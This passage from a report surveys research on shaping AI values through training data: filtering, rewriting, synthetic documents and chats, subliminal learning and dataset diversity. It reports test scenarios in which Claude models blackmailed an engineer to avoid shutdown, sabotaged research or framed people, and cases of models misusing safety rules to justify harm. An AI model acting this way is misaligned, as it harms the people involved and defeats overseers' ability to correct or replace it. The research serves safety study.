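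O'Brien and colleagues tested such a filter in their 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, removing text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The gap in their knowledge persisted through as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering had not made them unwilling to help.

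Models trained on old text support the same conclusion, because they depend on filtering by date. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on historical events. By the looser of two marking schemes, talkie could explain 53.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. A few leaks still got past the filters. Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations, both after talkie's cutoff, got into that model. Information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into Luo and colleagues' own model, because library records can date a journal by its first issue, which let later volumes through the filter.

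Tendencies such as dishonesty are probably harder to remove than dangerous knowledge. Knowing how to carry out a dangerous procedure depends on facts found in a limited number of documents, but dishonesty requires no special facts, and examples of it appear in novels, trial records and history books. A model that has never seen a harmful request has also had no chance to learn to refuse one.

Maini and colleagues ran into this problem in *Safety Pretraining*, also from 2025. They trained a classifier to score web text for safety, but found that training a model only on the safe text wasn't enough. So they added rewritten versions of harmful pages, conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and lessons explaining why something is wrong. They also put a special marker in harmful passages. The full set of measures cut the share of attacks that got a harmful answer from 38.8%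 to 8.4%, with no loss on general tests. Much of the added text was synthetic and written for the purpose, so the result supports commissioning at least as much as filtering.

Li and colleagues found that filtering can even make later correction harder. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, another 2025 paper, they trained billion-parameter models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the untreated models more toxic. But after the researchers applied methods for reducing toxicity, the models trained on some 4chan text had a better balance of low toxicity and general ability than those trained on none.

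Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents toxicity internally. One of their correction methods finds a direction v in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxic text, and pushes the activity h away from it as the model writes. In simplified form:

h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. If a model was trained on little toxic text, its direction for toxicity overlaps with its directions for other concepts, so pushing against it damages those concepts too. Training on more toxic text makes the direction more distinct.

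Maini and colleagues tested whether a model gives harmful help, while Li and colleagues tested whether it writes abusive text. Neither paper supports relying on removal alone. Their findings could both hold if a model benefits from seeing bad conduct when something in the training also marks it as bad, but neither group tested this directly.

Filters can also have unintended effects on values. Arnett and colleagues cite earlier research showing that pornography filters also removed writing by or about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. Word lists are especially crude when applied to old text. In one newspaper collection, "bitch" always referred to a female dog or other animal. A toxicity classifier trained on web text did little better, giving higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or words such as "army". Kandpal and colleagues screened their pre-1929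 books with classifiers trained on online comments, so they may also have lost some harmless pages.

### Labelling and rewriting

A developer can also keep a harmful text and label it. Arnett and colleagues propose adding a content warning to mildly toxic passages. The marker that Maini and colleagues used works similarly. During training, the model learns which kinds of text go with the marker. When the model later writes an answer, software can steer it away from continuations it associates with the marker. This lets the model learn from harmful passages while discouraging it from writing like them.

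Arnett and colleagues propose rewriting the worst passages. If a newspaper from 1890 reports a theft and mocks the accused man for being an immigrant, a rewritten version could keep the theft and the trial but drop the mockery. This preserves information that a filter would remove, which matters when old text is scarce. It also leaves many small moral decisions to the model that does the rewriting. The model might keep the mockery as part of the historical record, or soften the account until a reader can't tell that the trial was unfair.

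Some rewriting is not meant to change values. Langlais and colleagues used a language model to repair scanning errors in Common Corpus, and on badly damaged pages it may write new text instead of correcting the original. Rewriting that is meant to change values goes much further, and produces synthetic data on a subject that somebody else chose. It can also undo the work of clearing licences. Under the Common Pile's rules, a rewritten page would no longer qualify if the model that rewrote it was trained on unlicensed text.

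## Generating the data with language models

Language models can write new text to a brief as well as rewrite old newspaper reports, and several groups published results from generating text this way in 2026. The most detailed come from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in an invented scenario to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the safety training, where nearly all the examples were ordinary chats in which the model didn't work as an agent with tools such as email. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

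### Teaching reasons as well as actions

The researchers tested models in three scenarios that gave them the chance to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like these, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. This lowered the rate only to 15%.

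They then gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the replies, and removed the instructions before training. The most effective instructions were to admit uncertainty, work openly within the rules and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant made the right choice in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it spent more of each reply on its ethical reasons. Training on these replies cut the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain.

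A third dataset, which the researchers call "difficult advice", looked much less like the test because the user faced the dilemma. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automatic defence should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, says the decision belongs with the operations teams, the company's leaders and perhaps regulators, and asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers.

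| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with the right choice | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning in the replies | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The pipeline for the advice dataset has six steps:

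1. Divide Anthropic's constitution into sections that separate prompts can cover.
2. Generate situations in which a user wants help with a hard problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and rewrite it, with guidance on what makes a good one.
5. Generate a reply, using temporary instructions that encourage answers in line with the constitution.
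6. Have Claude reread the whole exchange next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the reply to fit it better.

To find out which steps mattered, Kutasov and colleagues left out one step at a time and trained a new model on the resulting data. Without step 4, the rate of misaligned choices was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full pipeline's rate. Without step 6, which rewrites the replies with the constitution at hand, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so nearly all of the benefit depended on that step.

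The 19% is surprising, because those replies had still gone through step 5, and similar instructions had been enough to reach 3% on the scenarios that resembled the test. Possibly the advice dataset was too small, at about a tenth of the size, or examples so different from the test scenarios need better reasoning to affect the results at all. The researchers don't settle this, so a developer shouldn't assume that a single draft written from good instructions will be enough.

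The advice data also improved the model's behaviour outside the test more than the test-like scenarios did. On an automated assessment covering many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on it had the best overall score, ahead of both models trained on test-like scenarios. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Because its training scenarios were so close to the test, its test result was a poor guide to its general conduct.

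### Documents about the constitution

Claude also wrote documents for synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated articles, stories and reports that resemble pretraining text rather than chat. Kutasov and colleagues asked Claude for about a hundred types of document and then for several subtypes of each, such as a French podcast known for skepticism about AI progress. Claude drafted several documents for each subtype. A fresh copy of Claude revised each draft, and a final scoring step removed documents that didn't fit the constitution.

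The researchers worried that invented facts could make the model less accurate, so their prompts required the documents to avoid dates, links and detailed claims about the world. Some documents had to be critical of the constitution, because real writing about it would include criticism. The prompts also banned names that Claude overused, including Chen, Johnson and Sarah.

The researchers converted some of the documents into questions and answers to see whether the format mattered. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas training a model to state unfamiliar facts in a chat may teach it that the assistant makes things up. The difference between the two formats was smaller on open-ended questions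 about values.

In these experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to recite it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Training on a large set of documents, with an emphasis on fictional stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The advice dataset seems far more efficient, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the 65% and 19% figures come from a different starting model and cover only blackmail.

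The stories portray an AI that acts in line with the constitution, and they don't target blackmail. About 12,000 of them also show what the researchers call good "mental health", with characters who set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations. A narrator can explain why a character acts, which a chat transcript rarely does. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

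To see whether the effects survive later training, the researchers put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. Three had trained on the documents and one had not, and the three kept their advantage throughout. This is encouraging, but it was not a hard test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Long training on coding tasks, with rewards only for working code, would be a harder test.

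Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their tests cover only some kinds of misconduct, and they can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would still cause harm. They don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and other companies' models may respond differently.

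### Hyperstition's novels

Another project, Aaron Silverbook's Hyperstition AI, tested whether fiction alone could shape a model's values. It generated 5,000 novels in which an AI behaves well. Silverbook reports on a grant page, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, that $5,000 from the grant went towards generating about a billion tokens of text.

*Silicon Morality Plays*, the first progress report, says that models were bad at planning plots and ending them at the right point. Silverbook therefore gave them outlines of existing works. In one of the resulting novels, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion. Blog readers sent in about 200 plot suggestions, but most had too little structure for a model to follow.

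In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such stories on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using a test in which the model chooses between a good and a bad action. Adding about 880 million tokens of the rewritten classics during midtraining gave what they call a negative result. Generated documents about how AIs should act in high-stakes situations worked far better. When the main experiment spread such documents through all of the base model's training, bad choices fell from 45% to 9%.

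The comparison favours those documents because the researchers generated thousands of them from each test question. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions they had held back, so the models hadn't simply memorised answers. But the held-back questions had the same format and dealt with similar dangers. Tice and colleagues also point out that many of a story's words describe scenery, plot and other characters.

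Hyperstition's second collection had 40,000 stories about angelic beings who are always good to humans. The plan was to train a model on them and then tell it that it was one of these beings. The models that wrote the stories had trouble with principles such as opposing racism, because the obvious plot needs a racist villain. Tice and colleagues trained a model on nearly 29,000 stories of this kind. When they told the model it was such a being, it made fewer bad choices than an ordinary model. But they had also filtered most discussion of AI out of its training data, and filtering alone had cut bad choices from 45% to 31% in another comparison. *Special Persona Training*, the project's second report, calls the result mildly positive, and its author is now more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to shape character.

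Anthropic's better results with stories don't necessarily contradict this. Its models were more capable, its stories explained the characters' decisions, and the largest gains came from mixing stories with documents about the constitution. Nobody has trained the same model separately on each company's stories and compared the results.

### One set of examples, two values

The same examples can fit several values, so a model may learn one that the developer didn't intend. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show how training on documents before fine-tuning can determine which value the model learns. They wrote two specifications that explain the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. In one, the assistant has these tastes because it likes affordable things, and in the other, because it likes things associated with America. They generated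 documents discussing each specification and trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats about cheese.

The two models also differed on subjects the chats never mentioned. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the intended values less strongly.

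In the mistake-reporting brief, a reply that admits a £412 error fits both an assistant that cares about the user's accounts and one that wants to look humble. The brief's requirements for what each reply contains are meant to rule out the second reading. A developer could also first train the model on generated articles that explain why the assistant reports its mistakes.

Li, Wichers and colleagues tried the method on scenarios like Anthropic's, in which an AI working with company email learns that it may be replaced. Their specification explains how fear of being switched off can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Training on documents and then example chats reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training only on chats with written-out reasoning reduced it to 48% and 14%. But enough of those chats alone brought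 Qwen3-32B's misconduct close to zero, so the documents may matter less to a developer with plenty of good examples.

They also compared two ways of expanding a short list of rules, by explaining the reasons behind each rule or by adding more detailed subrules. Both reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to stop a model from misusing its own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with extra subrules and 2% with explanations.

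The effect is easier to undo than Li, Wichers and colleagues first reported. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* describes an attempt to reproduce it using reconstructed training code and some reconstructed data. When 2% of the later chats contradicted the specification, the rate of misconduct in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, still below the 65% measured without the documents. When 20% did, no benefit remained compared with the original model.

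### Patterns that spread through a whole dataset

Google DeepMind adapted both Anthropic methods for Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. Its interpretability team wrote a short list of good traits. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro then generated documents about an AI with those traits, and chats in which the assistant showed them. The chats were mostly short requests for advice, and the team tested the trained models in situations unlike them. In one test, the model plays a therapist while another model plays a client with delusions who keeps pressing the therapist to agree.

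Fine-tuning on the chats improved behaviour on all four safety tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Training on the documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the chats, but it was much harder to get right. The team went many weeks without a positive result, and its early models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Some models also lost other abilities, which can make safety test results misleading. For example, a model that has forgotten how to use email can't leak documents by email.

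The team's most useful finding for anyone writing a brief came from trying to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague. The team generated chats in which the assistant did this. Each chat was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" If nearly every example calls for a trait, the model can learn to show it in every situation. This is a reason for the mistake-reporting brief to ask for some texts without a mistake, perhaps more than one in five.

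To find such patterns before training, Google DeepMind has a model list habits that recur in batches of examples, then count how often each occurs in a larger sample. One common habit was opening with emotional reassurance. After the team removed the examples that did this and trained again, the share of replies that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. The retrained model agreed with delusions about as often as before, so the habit hadn't been causing that problem.

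### Documents about compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied concern for animals because companies rarely train for it, so other safety training would be less likely to confuse the results. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 generated documents that link AI assistants with this concern, and another on a similar number of questions and answers with the same outlook. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the model trained on questions and answers scored 40%.

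The gap alone is weak evidence about format, because the first model trained on about 5.1 million tokens of documents and the second on only 190,000 tokens of answers. The first model's advantage also shrank as the researchers continued training on ordinary instructions. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%. Anthropic, by contrast, found that the effect persisted, but its later training rewarded related behaviour, whereas the later training here had nothing to do with animals.

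A better control used documents about urban density from the same pipeline. The model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% on the animal test, against 44.8% for the control. The first model also showed more compassion for humans, although its documents never mentioned them. Since a language model wrote both sets of documents, the difference comes from their subject matter.

Another problem is that Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents cited fictitious research. Their template presented empathy for other species as a natural result of training an AI to be a good assistant, and credited supporting research to an institution picked at random from a list of 50. They found such appeals to authority especially effective. Anthropic, by contrast, prohibited this kind of invention in its prompts, and a developer who wants an honest model has good reason not to teach it compassion through made-up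 studies.

### What the generating model passes on

Changing the generating model can change the result even when the instructions stay the same. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same templates to three models and trained a copy of Llama on each set of documents. The copy trained on text from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.7% on the animal test, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast. They trained only one copy for each generator, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also marked the test. It may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing, so the ranking needs checking with a different marker.

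A generator can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to the trait. According to Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025, and Nature published the study in 2026. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it says "cat" more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

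*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the effect usually requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. It also points out that a test with favourite animals doesn't show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or just become more likely to mention cats. That difference is important for a developer concerned with values.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that it reproduces reliably, but that its strength depends on the trait, the task and the model, and one model didn't show it at all. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it comes from a common shortcut in fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the model's original table of numbers W₀ alone and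 trains two much smaller tables, B and A, to adjust it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r sets the size of the small tables, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning trains 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains only 64,000. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

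The effect also depended on the prompt. When the test used the same opening instructions as training, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. Without those instructions, it mentioned wolves in about 13%. This suggests the risk is small for many developers. However, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI hasn't published how that service works.

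Subliminal learning might explain part of Anthropic's success, although the visible reasoning in the training data is the more obvious explanation. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher a trait through instructions that the student never saw. Kutasov and colleagues likewise gave Claude ethical instructions, removed them and trained a Claude model on the replies. A developer could test for subliminal learning by having an unrelated model write replies under the same instructions. If subliminal learning did contribute, human writers couldn't reproduce that part of the improvement, however good their reasoning.

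A developer can't avoid the problem by having the model score text instead of writing it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, scored by a judge model, and the student still picked up the judge's hidden preference. The researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model. Using another company's model to write or score the text should therefore reduce this risk, though it brings in that model's visible habits.

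### What people still supply

People decide what the generated text is for and what counts as a good example. Anthropic's pipeline starts from its constitution, and Google DeepMind's starts from a list of traits. Google DeepMind suspects that documents work better if the list also explains how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compiled their lists of topics by hand.

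People also have to read many drafts to notice what is wrong with them. Kutasov and colleagues published their guidance to Claude on improving the invented users' messages. In it, they point out that the users introduce themselves by name, give too much background and write in neat paragraphs, and that some scenarios credit the assistant with tools it doesn't have.

How much of a dataset people can review depends on its size. At 250 words a minute, one person could read the 3 million tokens of advice in about 150 hours. Anthropic's largest set of documents had over 300 million tokens, which would take the same reader more than seven years of full-time work. For a set that large, people can read samples and check the automatic filters, but no one will read most of the text before the model is trained on it. The mistake-reporting brief's rule that two reviewers must accept every text would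 be impractical at that scale, unless the reviewers were also models.

These experiments strongly support writing text for a purpose. They don't test whether a human author would do better or worse, because none compares generated text with text people wrote to the same brief. Anthropic's pipeline would make such a test fairly simple. A developer could keep the users' messages from step 4, have people write half of the replies while consulting the constitution, and have Claude write the other half. It could then train one model on each set and compare how the models behave when they face a dilemma themselves.

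## Comparing the diversity of the sources

People and a language model could follow the same brief and still produce datasets that differ greatly in variety. Variety matters because a training example always contains more than the behaviour the developer wants to teach. If every confession in a dataset concerns an invoice, the model may learn to confess only about invoices, because that behaviour fits the data equally well.

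*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced an error of this kind in Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to its published training data. About 250 examples taught the assistant to correct false claims about inventions. In one, the user asks when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the assistant replies that he didn't. But the trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked a question in the same form. When the researchers trained models on different mixtures of data, the error became less common if they removed the 250 examples or added similar questions about real inventions. The models still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time.

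Vocabulary can mislead a model in the same way. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses are in one set of coding exercises. The model sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for.

Narrow data doesn't always harm a model. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) put misleading patterns into either 10% or 90% of the training examples for several tasks. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%.

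How far a new situation is from the training examples also seems to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studied models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. How badly they behaved on a new prompt depended strongly on how close the prompt was to those examples in the model's internal activity. If good dispositions spread the same way, which the paper didn't test, more varied training examples would leave fewer situations far from every example. Such predictions need testing, because researchers have "repeatedly been surprised" by how models generalise, according to *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026).

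### What can vary

The texts for the mistake-reporting brief could differ in situation, from a wrong exchange rate to a mistranslated allergy warning, and in wording, with some replies blunt and others formal. They could also differ in viewpoint, since one writer may worry about the employer who loses money and another about the colleague who gets the blame. The brief currently asks only for requests and replies, but the texts could differ in document type too if the developer also ordered emails, incident reports and stories.

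Data that varies in one way may not vary in others. A model given a list of 2,000 occupations could write about 2,000 different situations but still start nearly every reply with "Before we continue, I need to correct something."

### Three measures and what they miss

Three short corrections illustrate how the common measures of diversity work: "I used the wrong exchange rate", "I used the wrong tax rate" and "Your train leaves at noon instead".

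Distinct-n depends only on the words. It divides the number of different n-word sequences in a dataset by the total number of n-word sequences. The three corrections have five two-word sequences each, or 15 in total. The second correction repeats "I used", "used the" and "the wrong", so 12 of the 15 are different and the score is 0.8.

This measure doesn't detect paraphrases. If "My currency conversion was out of date" replaced the second correction, the score would rise to 1, even though the first two texts would describe the same mistake. Differences in length can also distort the score, as Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap*.

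Average distance uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Suppose the two corrections about rates have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0 to the one about the train. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives distances of 0.1, 1 and 1, which average 0.7.

The average distance between texts can hide repetition. A set with 50 copies each of two unrelated texts has an average distance of about 0.5, roughly the same as a set of 100 different texts that are all 0.5 apart.

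The Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), separates these two cases by estimating how many different texts a set effectively contains. The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all N texts and divides every entry by N. The table's eigenvalues, λ, then add up to 1 and show how evenly the texts spread over separate directions:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and N if they have nothing in common. For the three corrections, the eigenvalues are 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033, so the score is about 2.2. The set of copies scores 2, and the set of 100 different texts scores about 19.

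The standard Vendi score can still be insensitive to rare texts or a few duplicates. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers versions that are more sensitive to one or the other. None of these versions, nor either of the other two measures, distinguishes useful variety from irrelevant variety, so adding a soup recipe to the three corrections would raise all three scores.

The result also depends on what the embedding represents. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding that represents meaning, the average distances were almost equal, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With one that represents style, they were 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The shared topics may partly explain the similar scores for meaning. They also mean that the difference in style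 reflects who wrote the essays, but Su and colleagues didn't train a model on the essays to see whether that difference mattered.

### How much models repeat themselves and each other

Stories leave more room for invention than essays on a set topic. Peeperkorn and colleagues took 53 story prompts from a Reddit forum, each with 50 stories that people had posted before language models were widely used. Five small models wrote 50 stories per prompt, continuing from the opening words of the human ones. The instruction-tuned versions, which were trained to act as assistants, wrote less varied stories than the base models. They also covered less of the range of the human stories, although more of their own stories fell within it.

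Peeperkorn and colleagues could test two of the models after each stage of training. Preference optimisation reduced variety most, SFT reduced it less, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had little effect. This is awkward for a developer, because the models that follow a brief best also produce the least varied output.

Model-written text may be getting less varied. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that newer instruction-tuned models produce text with less varied vocabulary and grammar than older models. By comparison, the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles were as varied in 2025 as in 2023.

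Using several models may not make the data much more diverse. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models often give similar answers. They had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

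*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. Among answers from the original study, even those with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they shared a subject and a format. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore weak evidence that they had the same ideas. There was still some convergence, since pairs of answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

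Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so a fair test would need human answers to the same request. Neither study has them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowd workers but suspected that chatbots had written most of the responses.

### Whether variety improves the trained model

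Most research on this question measures how well models perform tasks and provides little evidence about their values. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated datasets at seven levels of variety for two tasks, answering questions about a long text and completing short stories. They lowered the variety of the questions by replacing some with paraphrases of others, and the variety of the stories by giving the generator fewer topics. They then trained models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and on a similar amount of real data.

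More variety generally helped, but every generated dataset gave worse results than the real data. This was true even for the stories, where the generated data could be more varied. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the generated stories differed too much from the real ones, for example in length.

Zhu and colleagues measured how well each model predicted held-out examples from the real datasets, which favoured the models trained on real data because they had learned from the same kind of text. The result shows that variety can't make up for training text that doesn't resemble what the model will be given, but it doesn't show that human writing is better at teaching a disposition.

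Generated data sometimes helped when real data was scarce. Adding generated questions to about 2,200 real examples improved the models up to a point, but adding generated stories to about 2,000 real ones gradually made the models worse.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *C-VARC*, came closer to testing values. They collected about 258,000 short moral rules, each a judgement of a particular kind of action, and organised them around China's core socialist values. They then had a language model write two sets of 5,000 requests. For the first set, they gave the model only the name of a value and a type of scenario, and for the second they also gave it one of the rules. The same model answered both sets without seeing the value or the rule.

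The rules made the requests more varied. The average similarity between a request and its nearest neighbour was 0.70 with them and 0.87 without. They also improved the trained models' scores on a Chinese test of moral judgement:

| Model | Before training | Value name only | Value name and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.5% | 83.1% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 53.1% | 66.0% |

Training on the requests without rules made Llama worse than before, so a brief that only names a value can do harm. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that variety caused the improvement. The rules also made the requests more specific, which may have improved the answers. Pairing values with the wrong rules substantially worsened Qwen's results, so the rules' relevance probably mattered too. Since a model wrote both sets, the comparison is about the detail in the brief, not human authorship.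 The test measures moral judgement, not conduct.

### Human situations with model-written replies

A developer can have people supply the situations and a model write the replies. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this, using open models to write new answers to about 454,000 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. It compared the results with Magpie, a family of datasets in which models also write the prompts. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10.

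| Examples in each dataset | Human prompts, model answers | Model prompts, model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| 300,000 | 6.54 | 6.40 |

The first two rows are the best evidence, because the same model wrote the answers in both datasets. In the last row, a larger model answered the human prompts, which may explain some or all of their small advantage. With the full datasets, the human prompts gave better results for three of the four base models. The exception, OLMo 2, scored 6.49 with them and 6.85 with a Magpie dataset. The Magpie dataset had longer conversations than Ma and colleagues' dataset, which contained single exchanges.

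The quality of the answers mattered more than who wrote the prompts. The original conversations came with answers from 25 models available in 2023. Llama scored 4.15 when Ma and colleagues trained it on the best of those answers, and 6.82 when they trained it on new answers to the same collection of prompts. They didn't test answers written by people.

This is good evidence that having humans write the prompts helps with ordinary tasks, but not that commissioning prompts does, because the chatbot users wrote theirs for their own reasons. Ma and colleagues also didn't compare how varied the two sets of prompts were, so the human ones may have helped because they were more realistic rather than more varied.

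For values, the hybrid approach still looks promising. People can describe unusual circumstances that a model might not think of, and a model can revise each reply against a constitution. That revision step produced nearly all the benefit in Anthropic's advice dataset. But the replies could sound alike and reflect one model's view of what matters.

Chat logs are also a poor source of situations for some values. A user can't ask about a mistake that only the assistant has noticed. Ma and colleagues removed conversations flagged as toxic, which may have included some of the morally difficult ones. For the mistake-reporting brief, a developer could instead pay people in many occupations to describe errors they have seen at work, how each happened and whom it affected. They would have to write the descriptions themselves, since text pasted from a chatbot would be less varied. A model could then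 turn each description into a request and a reply.

### Adding variety to each source

The simplest way to get more varied texts from contractors is to hire more writers and order fewer texts from each, since 200 writers can provide several times as many effectively independent texts as 20. But writers who choose their own situations may all pick the same few. The developer can prevent this by assigning combinations of work, document type and user. Ten kinds of work, five document types and four kinds of user, such as hurried or expert, make 200 combinations, so an order of 2,000 texts would have ten for each.

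Each of the 200 writers should get ten different combinations, so that no setting is written in only one writer's style. Two of the ten texts for each combination should contain no mistake. This keeps the brief's one-in-five proportion and stops the model from learning, for example, that mistakes happen in bookkeeping but never in translation.

Some developers already mix settings on purpose. The safety training in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines single questions, longer conversations, jailbreaks and tasks that use tools, and includes harmless, borderline and harmful requests. The report doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture.

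A developer who relies on existing text can diversify it by drawing on more collections and limiting the share from each. Su and colleagues found that 1,000 lines from the Common Pile had a Vendi score of 90 when all of them were news, and 203 when they came from a mix of news, research abstracts, GitHub and YouTube. When the aim is to instill a disposition, extra collections help only if they contain passages that show it.

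Generated text offers the most ways to add variety, but some add less than they seem to. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made its metaphors more varied, as measured by their embeddings. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea also fell from 48% to about 34%, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise. Seeding each request with a different human situation is therefore probably better than asking for originality.

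Developers with access to a base model can also combine its word probabilities with those of its instruction-tuned version. When Peeperkorn and colleagues did this, stories became more varied for four of the five models, with no loss of quality on their automatic measure. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were mixed.

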